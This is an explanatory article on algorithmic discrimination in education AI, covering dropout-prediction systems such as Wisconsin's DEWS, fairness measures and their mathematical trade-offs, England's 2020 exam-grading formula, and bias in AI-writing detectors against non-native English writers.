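# Algorithmic discrimination in education AI and the rules meant to prevent it

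## How an education AI system can discriminate and how the difference is measured

Education AI is software that makes predictions or recommendations about students, scores or monitors them, or generates text about them. Some systems use a simple statistical model to turn a student's records into a probability. Some use a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, which is trained on very large amounts of text and can produce and assess writing. Schools, universities and public agencies use such software to choose which students an adviser should call, to mark essays, and to pick out exam recordings for staff to review. A system's provider is the organisation that builds or sells it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it on students. A college that deploys a system often has little say in how the provider built it.

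Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the design, data or use of an automated system leads to worse treatment or worse results for a legally protected group. A protected characteristic is a trait on which a law forbids discrimination, and the list differs between laws. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers sex, race, disability, religion, age and sexual orientation, among others. *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a review of the evidence by Baker and Hawn, warns against looking only at the groups these laws name, since researchers also have grounds to worry about rural students and the children of military families.

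Students can also lose out because the software never reaches them. *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Holstein and Doroudi, 2021) treats unequal access as a problem separate from bias in data or algorithms. It cites a 2015 survey in which 5% of American families with children had no computer of any kind and 15% had no internet subscription. A tutoring program that gives hints only in English shuts out some students who do have a computer, and free online courses disproportionately attract people who are already well off. Unequal access needs a different remedy from bias. Testing a system's errors reveals nothing about students who are not in its records, and giving a faulty system to more schools narrows the gap in access but exposes more students to the faults.

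### Where bias enters

Suppose a hypothetical college with 1,000 first-year students buys a dropout-alert system. The system calculates each student's risk of leaving from their enrolment record and puts every student above a cut-off on an adviser's list. Bias can enter when the provider designs the system, when the system learns from past data, and when the college uses it.

Designing a prediction system starts with choosing what to predict. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research replica of a dropout-alert system, built from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario. The college wants to find students who need help, but it records only who left. The researchers kept the college's definition of success, which was finishing the programme within the permitted time. Under that definition, students count as the same kind of failure whether they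 ran out of money, transferred to another institution or failed every course. If one group transfers more often than another, a system trained on this label will mark students in that group who are transferring as being in trouble.

The designer then chooses the inputs. The Ontario replica used 46, including age, gender, funding source, first language and part of the postcode. Some inputs are proxies, meaning that they carry information about a protected characteristic that the system is not given. Even if a provider deletes the ethnicity column, the postcode and first language can still carry much of the same information.

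The last design choice is the cut-off, the predicted probability above which a student is flagged as at risk. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) set the cut-off so that the share of students flagged matched the share who had dropped out in earlier years. A college with two advisers might instead flag only as many students as they can see. A lower cut-off flags more of the students who would leave, but also more of those who would stay. It seldom raises the share flagged by the same amount in two groups, because their scores are spread differently.

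The second stage is training data. A model learns from data about earlier students, which includes the effects of unfair decisions made about them. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model that becomes more accurate by predicting a final grade five points lower for anyone in a particular group. In another of their examples, if staff write up a fight when students of one race are involved but ignore the same behaviour in others, the records will show a difference in conduct that is partly a difference in record-keeping. This kind of error is unusually hard to catch because the obvious test of a model is to compare its predictions with the records, and predictions that reproduce the staff's prejudice will match those records very well.

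Underrepresentation in the data causes a different problem. Training usually minimises the total error over all students, so, as Holstein and Doroudi explain, a model reduces that error most by fitting the majority closely, even if it predicts poorly for everyone else. Baker and Hawn describe a graduation model that worked poorly for Indigenous students, who made up a very small part of its data. In the Ontario records, non-binary students, students who declined to state a gender and students with no gender on file shared a single category of 154 people, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Past support also distorts the data. A struggling student who recovered with an adviser's help appears as someone who was never at risk, and McConvey and colleagues had no record of who had received such support.

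Once the college puts the system into service, the same scores can do good or harm depending on how staff use them. One adviser may phone a flagged student, while another may steer the student away from a demanding course. Baker and Hawn give the example of a tool built to help teachers notice when students are losing interest, which a school then uses to assign participation grades. The college also decides which students the system scores, for instance whether it includes part-time students, and whether anyone can challenge the result.

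McConvey and colleagues describe the usual contracts, under which the provider controls the model's inputs, outcome and training, the college sees only the scores, and the student sees nothing. They sketch a composite international student who is in his first semester and struggling with coursework in his third language. The model rates him safe because it was trained on data from years when most international students finished. He is therefore never flagged and has no decision to appeal.

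England's 2020 exam grades are an example of bias by design without machine learning. After the government cancelled that summer's exams, the regulator Ofqual had teachers submit a grade and a rank order for every student. It then applied a formula that predicted each school's spread of grades in a subject from the school's past results, adjusted for how well the new students had done in earlier exams. A school's weak record could therefore lower a strong student's grade. Past results predict small groups poorly, so the smallest classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous, and classes of between about 5 and 15 students got a blend of the teachers' grades and the formula's. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) shows that the formula lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades. The share of grades at A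 or above rose by 4.7 percentage points on 2019 at private schools, by 2.0 at comprehensives and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Ofqual attributed such differences mainly to small classes, and the counts in its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) support this. About 8% of private-school entries came from small classes, against 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. Four days after results day, Ofqual announced that students would get the higher of their teacher's grade and the formula's. It is much less clear whether the formula also discriminated in the legal sense. Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias by protected characteristic, and its *Annex Q* (2020) shows that cuts were similar in size for richer and poorer students, though somewhat larger for richer students at the top grades and for poorer students at lower grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation's review,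 *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, accepted that gaps between groups had not widened in aggregate. But it faulted the lack of public discussion of the group differences already present in schools' past results, and noted that there had been little human checking of individual grades.

### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose the invented college knew which students would drop out if nobody stepped in, which no real college knows. It has 1,000 students, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. In group A 80 would drop out, and in group B 40 would, so the base rate, meaning how common the predicted outcome is in a group, is 10% in A and 20% in B. The system flags 64 of the 80 dropouts in group A and 32 of the 40 in group B. It also flags 72 students in group A and 32 in group B who would have stayed.

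Four measures describe how the system treats each group. The selection rate is the share of the group that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share it flags among students who would stay, and the false negative rate is the share it misses among students who would leave. The detection rate, or recall, is 100% minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The last column of the table shows group B again after a repair that removes half of its false flags.

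| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17% (136 of 800) | 32% (64 of 200) | 24% (48 of 200) |
| False negative rate | 20% (16 of 80) | 20% (8 of 40) | 20% (8 of 40) |
| False positive rate | 10% (72 of 720) | 20% (32 of 160) | 10% (16 of 160) |
| Precision | 47% (64 of 136) | 50% (32 of 64) | 67% (32 of 48) |

The provider can correctly report from the first two columns of figures that the system finds four out of five future dropouts in both groups, and that about half of its flags are right in each group. A student in group B can reply, also correctly, that students in her group who were never going to leave are twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group A.

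Which of these gaps matters more depends on what a flag does to a student. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of risk scores for criminal defendants, Chouldechova (2017) notes that a high-risk label may bring a penalty in one setting and something closer to a benefit in another. A dropout alert is supposed to benefit the student it flags. Baker, Hawn and Lee, in a chapter for the OECD, explain that if the system has poorer recall for a disadvantaged group, students who need help will not get it, and if it has poorer precision, students in that group will get interventions they do not need. The second harm seems milder, but it grows if the flag carries a stigma or stays with the student.

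"Positive" refers to whatever the model predicts, and not every study predicts failure. McConvey and colleagues predict success, so their false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser hears about, which would be a false negative in the table above. Error rates are also unreliable for small groups. With 40 dropouts in group B, one more or one fewer missed dropout changes the false negative rate by 2.5 percentage points, so an audit (a planned test of whether outputs or errors differ between groups) needs enough people in each group.

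### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The repair in the last column equalises the false positive rate at 10%, and in doing so pushes group B's precision up to 67% against A's 47%. Better programming would not make this go away. Start with the students in a group who would drop out. The detection rate fixes how many of them the system flags correctly. Precision then fixes how many wrong flags come along with the right ones; at 50% there is one wrong flag for each right one. The false positive rate divides those wrong flags by the number of students who would stay. In a group with a higher base rate there are proportionally more right flags, hence more wrong ones at the same precision, and fewer stayers to divide them among. Chouldechova puts this in one equation, where p is the base rate, PPV is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

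FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1/9 × 1.125 × 0.8, or 10%, and for group B 1/4 × 1 × 0.8, or 20%. If the two groups had exactly the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first term would differ, and B's false positive rate would be 2.25 times A's.

So the college can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once. It can accept the repaired version, but a flag is then more likely to be correct in group B than in group A, which gives advisers who know this a reason to treat the two groups' flags differently. It can match group A's false positive rate and precision in group B, but the system may then flag only 14 of group B's 40 real dropouts, along with 16 students who stay. Or it can require equal selection rates, which allows 34 flags in group B. If half of those are right, as now, the system finds 17 of the 40 dropouts. The repair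 is also harder than it looks in the table, because raising the cut-off for group B would normally lose some real dropouts along with the false flags. To remove 16 false flags and no true ones, the system would need better information about group B.

The result came out of an argument over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at any cut-off where high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups, the groups' error rates had to differ in some way.

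*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a companion result for scores before anyone applies a cut-off. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, so that about 30% of the students given a 30% risk leave, in both A and B. The second is that students who would leave have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that students who would stay do too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

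A few lines of algebra show why. When scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the group's dropouts and y that of its stayers. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Suppose the dropouts in both of the college's groups scored 0.5 on average. The stayers would then have to average about 0.06 in group A and 0.125 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires coming close to one of the two exceptions. Their theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it would also apply to a panel of experienced tutors rating students by hand.

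The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but they do not rule out improvement or justify a system that is worse for one group on every measure. They also take the base rate as given. Group B's 20% might reflect a college that serves those students badly, or a label that counts their transfers as failures, and in either case the base rate itself should be investigated. Since the measures cannot all be equal, someone has to choose among them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise concludes that practitioners must choose trade-offs that suit the setting because no metric is perfect. When a college buys its software, the provider has often already made that choice without telling anyone.

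### Different treatment, disparate impact and leaving race out

Lawyers also distinguish different treatment from disparate impact. Different treatment, called disparate treatment in American law and direct discrimination in European law, means treating similar people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in European law, means that a neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. Adding risk points for a student's ethnicity is different treatment. Adding them for living in certain postcodes may have a disparate impact if a minority group is concentrated there and the college cannot adequately justify the rule.

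None of the four measures corresponds directly to either idea. The invented system flags 32% of group B and 17% of group A, which is a reason to ask about disparate impact but does not prove it. One would still need to know whether a flag is a burden and whether the higher base rate justifies the difference. Lawyers in the United States also dispute how far civil-rights law covers disparate impact. Chouldechova argues more generally that disparate impact is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Reducing a disparate impact can also require something that looks much like different treatment. If the college raises the cut-off for group B alone to lower its false positive rate, some students with identical scores will get different results because they belong to different groups.

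A common response is to leave race and other protected characteristics out of the inputs. This removes the plainest form of different treatment, though it achieves little if the designer chose postcode because it tracks race. It also does not rule out disparate impact. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the scoring rule has no access to group membership, and the theorem still applies. Holstein and Doroudi cite a study of online courses in which several dropout models were more accurate for one sex than the other, although none used sex as an input.

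Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test, at a large American public university. They trained each dropout-prediction model twice on the records of earlier students, with and without four characteristics: gender, membership of an under-represented minority, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need. They then tested both versions on students who entered in 2018. For the 14,275 students in residential programmes, both versions were 83.9% accurate and identified 54.1% of the students who dropped out. Both also performed unequally between groups on all four characteristics, most of all in the share of dropouts they identified, and leaving the characteristics out hardly changed these gaps.

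Proxies explain only part of this. Yu and colleagues tried to predict the four characteristics from the remaining inputs and had plausible success only with gender. The characteristics were also weak predictors of dropping out, so adding them gave the model little new information. Where base rates differ, as they did here for minority and first-generation students, the arithmetic described in the previous section can produce gaps between groups even without a proxy.

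Including the four characteristics shifted the model's rankings in favour of the groups with higher dropout rates, contrary to the intuition behind leaving race out. On average, first-generation residential students ranked 62 places lower for risk and minority students 23 places lower, while their counterparts moved up. The shift was too small to change the formal fairness measures, but Yu and colleagues concluded that including the characteristics was the better choice. The finding comes from one university, where the groups' dropout rates were only a few percentage points apart. The effect could well be larger, or run the other way, where the gap is wide.

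Dropping the characteristics from a college's records as well as from the model creates a further problem. Baker and colleagues point out that finding out whether a model performs worse for some students requires data on who the students are, so that results can be compared by group, and that privacy rules against getting this data make the comparison impossible. If the invented college deleted its ethnicity column, the system would go on flagging the same students at much the same rates, but nobody would have the data to fill in the table.

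## Predicting which students will drop out or fail

Wisconsin ran a real alert system like the invented college's for about a decade. The state's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to raise high-school graduation rates and narrow the gaps between groups of students. Those gaps are among the widest in the United States. In 2019–20, over 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system using the department's own data and models in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

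### How Wisconsin labelled its students

DEWS gave each student in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15, a score from 0 to 100 that estimated their chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. A student who took five years counted as a failure, just like one who dropped out. The *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction guide for school staff, lists the inputs as the previous year's attendance, days of suspension or expulsion, changes of school and state test results, plus the student's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes". Perdomo and colleagues count more than 40 inputs and confirm that they included race, gender and family income.

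The department then converted the score into a label, using a threshold of 78.5 and a margin of error that was usually about 3 points. It labeled students high risk if their score plus the margin was below the threshold, low risk if their score minus the margin was above it, and moderate risk otherwise. With a 3-point margin, a student who scored 75 got the high-risk label and one who scored 76 got the moderate-risk label. Each year about 11% of students got the high-risk label and 6% the moderate-risk one.

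Twice a year, schools received a list of their students with green, yellow or red beside each name, as Wisconsin students recount in *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), an essay The Markup published after investigating DEWS. Counsellors mostly used the labels to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group. However, it never prescribed how schools should act on a score and never systematically collected data on the help students got, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper on prediction in public services.

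The students, who had founded their school's first Black Student Union after racist incidents there, learned of DEWS only when a reporter from The Markup contacted them. They write that its predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. The three-quarters figure must cover only students labeled moderate or high risk, because nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time. Just under 70% of the high-risk group and 83% of the moderate-risk group also graduated on time, so about three in four of these warnings were false.

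On race, Perdomo and colleagues seem at first to find the opposite. The scores generally understated students' chances of graduating on time, especially for White students. Among students whose actual chance was about 80%, White students scored around 35 and non-White students around 60. A school that worked up from the lowest scores would have reached these White students first, although both groups were equally at risk.

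Both findings can be true if the students' complaint is about how often the system flags students who go on to graduate. If a system had the same precision and the same detection rate for Black and White students, Chouldechova's equation and the 2019–20 graduation rates imply that it would still flag future graduates who are Black about five times as often as those who are White. So a Black student who was doing fine could be more likely than a White one to get a needless red label, while a Black student in real trouble got lower priority than a White student with the same risk.

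### What a high-risk label did

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label worked by comparing students just on either side of the cut-off, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. These students are nearly identical, but only those on one side get the label. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label and whatever help came with it are the likely cause. Comparing all high-risk students with all low-risk students would not show this, because the two groups would have graduated at different rates anyway. Of roughly 215,000 eighth-graders, 1,888 were within one point of the line between moderate and high risk and in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year.

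The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The estimate for moving from a low-risk to a moderate-risk label was 2.2 points, and its interval also included zero. The labels may therefore have had no effect, done slight harm, or helped a lot. Five points is about the difference in graduation rate between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles.

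The estimate is also a net figure, so if tutoring helped some students and a red label discouraged others, it would show only the difference. And because it compares students near a cut-off, it reveals little about those at greatest risk. Elsewhere, a federal trial that Perdomo and colleagues cite randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but suspensions and low grades had not changed.

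### Targeting schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the school and district, such as cohort size, average maths scores and local income. From a test group of about 40,000 students, they took the 11% whom each model rated least likely to graduate. Of the students picked by the individual model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model.

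Both groups had plenty of room to improve, so if some form of help added five percentage points to the chances of any student not already almost certain to graduate, giving it to either group would produce the same number of extra graduates. The school-level model does this well because Wisconsin is so segregated by income. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and over two-thirds of the students in those five are Black or Hispanic. Targeting schools also avoids labeling individual children, and it can direct money to things like smaller classes, which no one can give to a single student.

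The result depends heavily on the assumption that help works equally well for the students each model selects. Per 1,000 students selected, the individual model reaches about 390 who would not graduate on time and the school-level model about 320. If tutoring does most for students in the deepest trouble, that difference of 70 matters. But the school-level model could also do more good, since the students it selects have better attendance and test scores and may need less help to graduate. Struggling students in good schools are the most clearly disadvantaged by the school-level model. One in ten students in the test set fell outside its high-risk group even though the individual model put their chance of graduating below 90%. Perdomo and colleagues reply that counsellors in such schools have more time for these students, which is plausible, though the study did not test it. They also caution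 against applying the result to places as different as New York City.

Wisconsin has since adopted neither approach statewide. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the DEWS data on 12 October 2023, told districts to rely on local data, and said it was evaluating the system's future. That notice was still up in August 2026. The department's overview, *Early Warning Systems*, has the same notice for a related system that predicted readiness for college and careers.

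### Predicting who will finish college

The best-known figures on race and college prediction come from a 2023 paper by Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, published in *AERA Open* in 2024. *Inside the Black Box* used data on 15,244 students from the Education Longitudinal Study, a nationally representative survey that followed Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. The models predicted which students who attended a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation. The 27 inputs included grades, family background and features of the high school.

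The team trained four common types of model on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 30 random splits. Accuracy averaged 77% and did not differ significantly between the types. The table shows the results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
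|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

A later summary, *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025), gives slightly different rates, such as 20% instead of 19% for Black graduates, but the pattern is the same. The American Educational Research Association's press release, *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024), mistakenly calls the 33% and 28% in the last column false negatives, when they are wrong predictions of success.

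The press release also said that such algorithms underestimate the success of Black and Hispanic students. That is true of the students who graduated, but as whole groups, Black students did slightly worse than the model predicted and Hispanic students slightly better. The model's large error was overestimating the success of White and Asian students, by 12 and 16 points respectively. Much of the racial gap in errors comes from these overestimates. The researchers built the models themselves from data on people who are now around 40, so a commercial product trained on a college's current records could behave differently.

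Gándara and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the bias. Two change the data before training. The first gives extra weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups. It barely helped, which suggests that a shortage of such students in the data was not the main problem. The second adjusts inputs associated with race, such as native language, until they are similar across groups. This helped more, especially for Black students. The other two add a fairness requirement to the training itself, and one of these, exponentiated gradient reduction, narrowed the gaps most. Gándara and Anahideh report that techniques of this kind cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%.

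Most of the techniques lowered accuracy by only a point or two. The other in-training technique raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. That is a surprisingly large gain for a method that adds constraints, and it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. None of the four techniques closed every gap. All of them required the researchers to sort students into two groups, White and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other, so differences within each group could remain after the correction.

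### Who a wrong prediction harms

Whether a drop from 21% to 2% is good depends on how the college uses the predictions. If it uses them to decide whom to admit, then based on the table, it would turn away about 106 Black students and 86 White students who would have graduated for every 1,000 applicants from each group. If advisers use them to recommend courses, they may steer the same students away from demanding subjects.

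If the college uses the same predictions to offer tutoring, those 106 Black students get help they do not need, mostly at the college's expense. The students who lose out are those the model wrongly predicts will succeed, about 183 per 1,000 White students and 146 per 1,000 Black students. The tutoring list misses 65% of the White students who will not graduate and 33% of the Black students who will not. The same predictions that put Black students at a disadvantage in admissions therefore put White students at a disadvantage in tutoring. A correction that helps in admissions can also do harm in tutoring. Predicting success more readily for all Hispanic students helps those who would graduate get admitted, but it also takes some who are struggling off the tutoring list.

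A false alarm can harm a student even when it leads to tutoring. Gándara and colleagues warn that staff may start to treat minority students as less likely to succeed. The students who wrote for The Markup said the labels were hurtful. In Wisconsin, the latest DEWS result appeared on the student's profile, where staff could see it even if they had opened the profile for another reason. But neither evaluation measured whether teachers expected less of flagged students, so the size of this harm is unknown.

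The direction of a model's bias can also depend on where a college sets its cut-off for offering help. In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) used records from Virginia's community colleges to build two models, neither of which used race. One predicted whether a student would pass a course with at least a C, and the other whether a student would earn a degree or certificate within six years. Judged by overall error rates, both models seemed to underestimate Black students' chances of success. But a college with few tutors needs accurate predictions for students near its cut-off, and for those students the models overestimated Black students' chances.

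If the colleges had offered help to the 30% of students with the lowest course scores, 47% of the Black students chosen would have passed without it, compared with 54% of the White students chosen. Some Black students would have gone without help while White students at lower risk received it. Bird and colleagues calculate that the colleges would have to select 23% to 25% more Black students, depending on the cut-off, to remove this imbalance. In the degree model, the imbalance was nearly four times as large for a college helping the bottom tenth of students as for one helping the bottom half.

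### Whether to give the model a student's race

The main argument for including race is that the same record can mean different things for different students. In the Virginia data, a student's age was the second most important predictor of passing a course for White students but only the tenth for Black students. A single model has to use one weight for everyone, usually the one that suits the majority, so adding race should improve predictions for each group.

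When Bird and colleagues added race to their Virginia models, the usual measure of how well a model ranks students hardly changed for either group, but different students fell below the cut-off. In the course model, including race lowered Black students' predicted chances of passing, so more of them would have qualified for help and the imbalance shrank. However, the model would also have flagged more Black students who were going to pass. In the degree model, race had almost no predictive value once the other inputs were included. Adding it made the imbalance slightly worse, and training a separate model for each race made it much worse at most cut-offs.

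The course model result is hard to reconcile with that of Yu and colleagues, who favour including race. At their university, adding protected characteristics moved minority students down the risk list, which they considered fairer because it narrowed the gap in predicted risk. In Virginia, adding race to the course model moved Black students up the list, which Bird and colleagues considered less biased because students on the list get help. Adding race increased bias in their degree model, so they conclude that bias has to be judged case by case.

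Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023) argue in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* that demographic inputs make predictions harder to act on, may reinforce bias, and force students into crude categories. An adviser can help a student with absences, for example, but can't change the student's race. They take seriously the objection that ignoring race is itself a kind of racism, but conclude that, on balance, colleges should use demographic data to check a model's fairness, not to make predictions.

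Neither including race nor leaving it out reliably gives better error rates. Leaving it out changed almost nothing in the study by Yu and colleagues, while in Virginia it helped one model and hurt the other. It might not have changed many labels in Wisconsin either, since Perdomo and colleagues found that race was only weakly related to graduation among students at the same school. A college can settle the question for its own students by running the model on past records with and without race and checking which students move across the cut-off.

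Collecting better information about students may reduce the imbalance more than either policy. In Virginia, the imbalance was more than twice as large for first-term students as for returning students. The colleges knew least about first-term students, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term. Bird and colleagues suggest adding data from high-school transcripts or a survey at enrolment.

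### What colleges can change in a system they buy

A college that buys its predictions can seldom try any of this. McConvey and colleagues describe two kinds of product. Companies such as EAB and Civitas Learning sell finished systems that deliver predictions, while DataRobot and H2O.ai sell platforms that choose and build a model automatically. The data scientists at the Ontario college could not adjust the algorithm their platform had selected and could only give it more data. A college in that position can only correct the scores after it receives them, for instance by changing the cut-off for some groups.

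McConvey and colleagues used their replica of a dropout-alert system to test six corrections that need no access to the vendor's model. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two of the corrections favoured groups that were already doing well, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served under all six. The researchers call this "fairness theatre": the fairness figures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. The test covered one college under simulated contract terms, so other corrections or student populations might give better results.

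Vendors' own models remain largely unexamined. The Ontario study used a replica, while Gándara's team and Bird and colleagues, whose Virginia study appeared in a journal in 2025, built their own models. Many vendors treat their models as proprietary. Bird and colleagues advise colleges to choose a vendor that will document how it has tested for bias in a similar setting, and to ask for the raw scores. Colleges already have records of which students passed or graduated, and most of the Virginia analysis needed only those records and the scores.

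## AI-writing detectors and students who write in a second language

An AI-writing detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A false positive, meaning an essay that the student wrote but the detector flagged, can lead to a misconduct hearing, while a wrong dropout alert may lead to an unneeded phone call. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker used at more than 16,000 institutions, added a detector in April 2023. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes how teachers soon began getting alerts about international students' own work. Writing in a second language is not usually a protected characteristic, but it is closely tied to national origin, which is protected under American law.

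### How a detector turns text into a score

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The simplest detectors run an essay through such a model and look up the probability it gave to each word the student actually used. After "The results of the experiment were", the word "good" is fairly probable and "equivocal" much less so. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, give the usual formula for averaging these probabilities over a text of N words (strictly tokens, which can be parts of words):

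entropy = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of log P(each word, given all the words before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the entropy. A perplexity of 12 means each next word was about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely words. Language models mostly write by picking words to which they assign a high probability, so their text tends to have low perplexity. In one of Al Ali and colleagues' collections of Czech texts, entropy averaged 2.14 for machine-written text and 3.30 for human writing. The detector flags text with a perplexity below a cut-off.

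Some detectors also measure how much predictability varies through the text, often called burstiness. People tend to mix routine sentences with surprising ones. A learner who sticks to common words and a few safe sentence patterns writes text that is predictable and even. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that researchers have reported both traits in non-native writing. Native speakers who write plainly run a similar risk. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, found detectors especially prone to misclassify easy-to-read texts.

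A small vocabulary lowers perplexity, while mistakes raise it, because a misspelt word or a wrong ending is improbable. In English, the effect of vocabulary seems to be larger. Al Ali and colleagues measured an average entropy of 2.5 for essays by Chinese learners and 2.99 for essays by American schoolchildren, or perplexities of roughly 12 and 20. In Czech, which has many more endings to get wrong, learners' essays were less predictable than native speakers'. If this explanation is right, the English learners most at risk of being wrongly flagged are those who have a limited vocabulary and make few errors.

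The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram are classifiers, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes as neural networks that learn from examples of human and machine text. Pangram's developers pair human samples with closely matching machine-written ones, which should make the network learn differences in style rather than subject. A classifier may learn to use predictable words as a signal without being programmed to. If its human examples include few essays by English learners, it can learn to treat plain English as a sign of machine writing, much as a dropout-prediction model fits the majority of students and predicts poorly for everyone else.

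### The 2023 study that began the dispute

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors in March 2023: Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, OpenAI's, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. They used 91 essays from a Chinese forum for people preparing for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All the TOEFL essays dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

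On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones (61.3% and 5.1% in the journal version). All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one. A teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged the essay would have found grounds to accuse nearly all of these writers.

The team then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's. The false positive rate fell to 11.77%, and perplexity rose. When they asked it to simplify the wording of the American essays, the rate for those essays rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. The first result is good evidence that vocabulary mattered, since the detectors flagged fewer essays even though a machine had reworded them. The second is weaker evidence than the size of the increase suggests, because ChatGPT had rewritten the American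 essays too, so detectors that flagged them were partly right.

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups also differed in more than their first language, since one was practising for a test that rewards set structures and the other consisted of thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds writing for school. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detecting AI writing in Russian, suggests that such gaps may come partly from the conditions in which a group usually writes.

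### What larger and newer tests found

The earliest large test to find no gap came from ETS, which runs both the TOEFL and the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study. In a 2024 paper, Jiang and colleagues reported that their detectors for GRE essays were close to 100% accurate, with no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. ETS had trained these detectors on the same kind of essay it tested them on, so the result shows that a fair detector is possible but is weak evidence about the products universities buy.

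*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 publicly available detection systems on 41,743 American school essays, 10,664 of them by English learners. On average, 12 of the 16 scored learners' essays as more machine-like, but usually only slightly. Learner status had a statistically significant and more than marginal effect in only four systems, three of which were poor at telling human from machine text. Desklib, the most accurate system, scored learners and other students almost identically. The systems were much more likely to misclassify essays by non-White learners than essays by White learners.

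Whether an essay is flagged as AI-written can depend more on the detector than on who wrote it. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the same texts. Editing by native speakers did not reliably lower the rates. It cut one detector's rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 25% to 32%. The study had no native-speaker comparison group, though a detector that flags every manuscript is unusable with or without one. One author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

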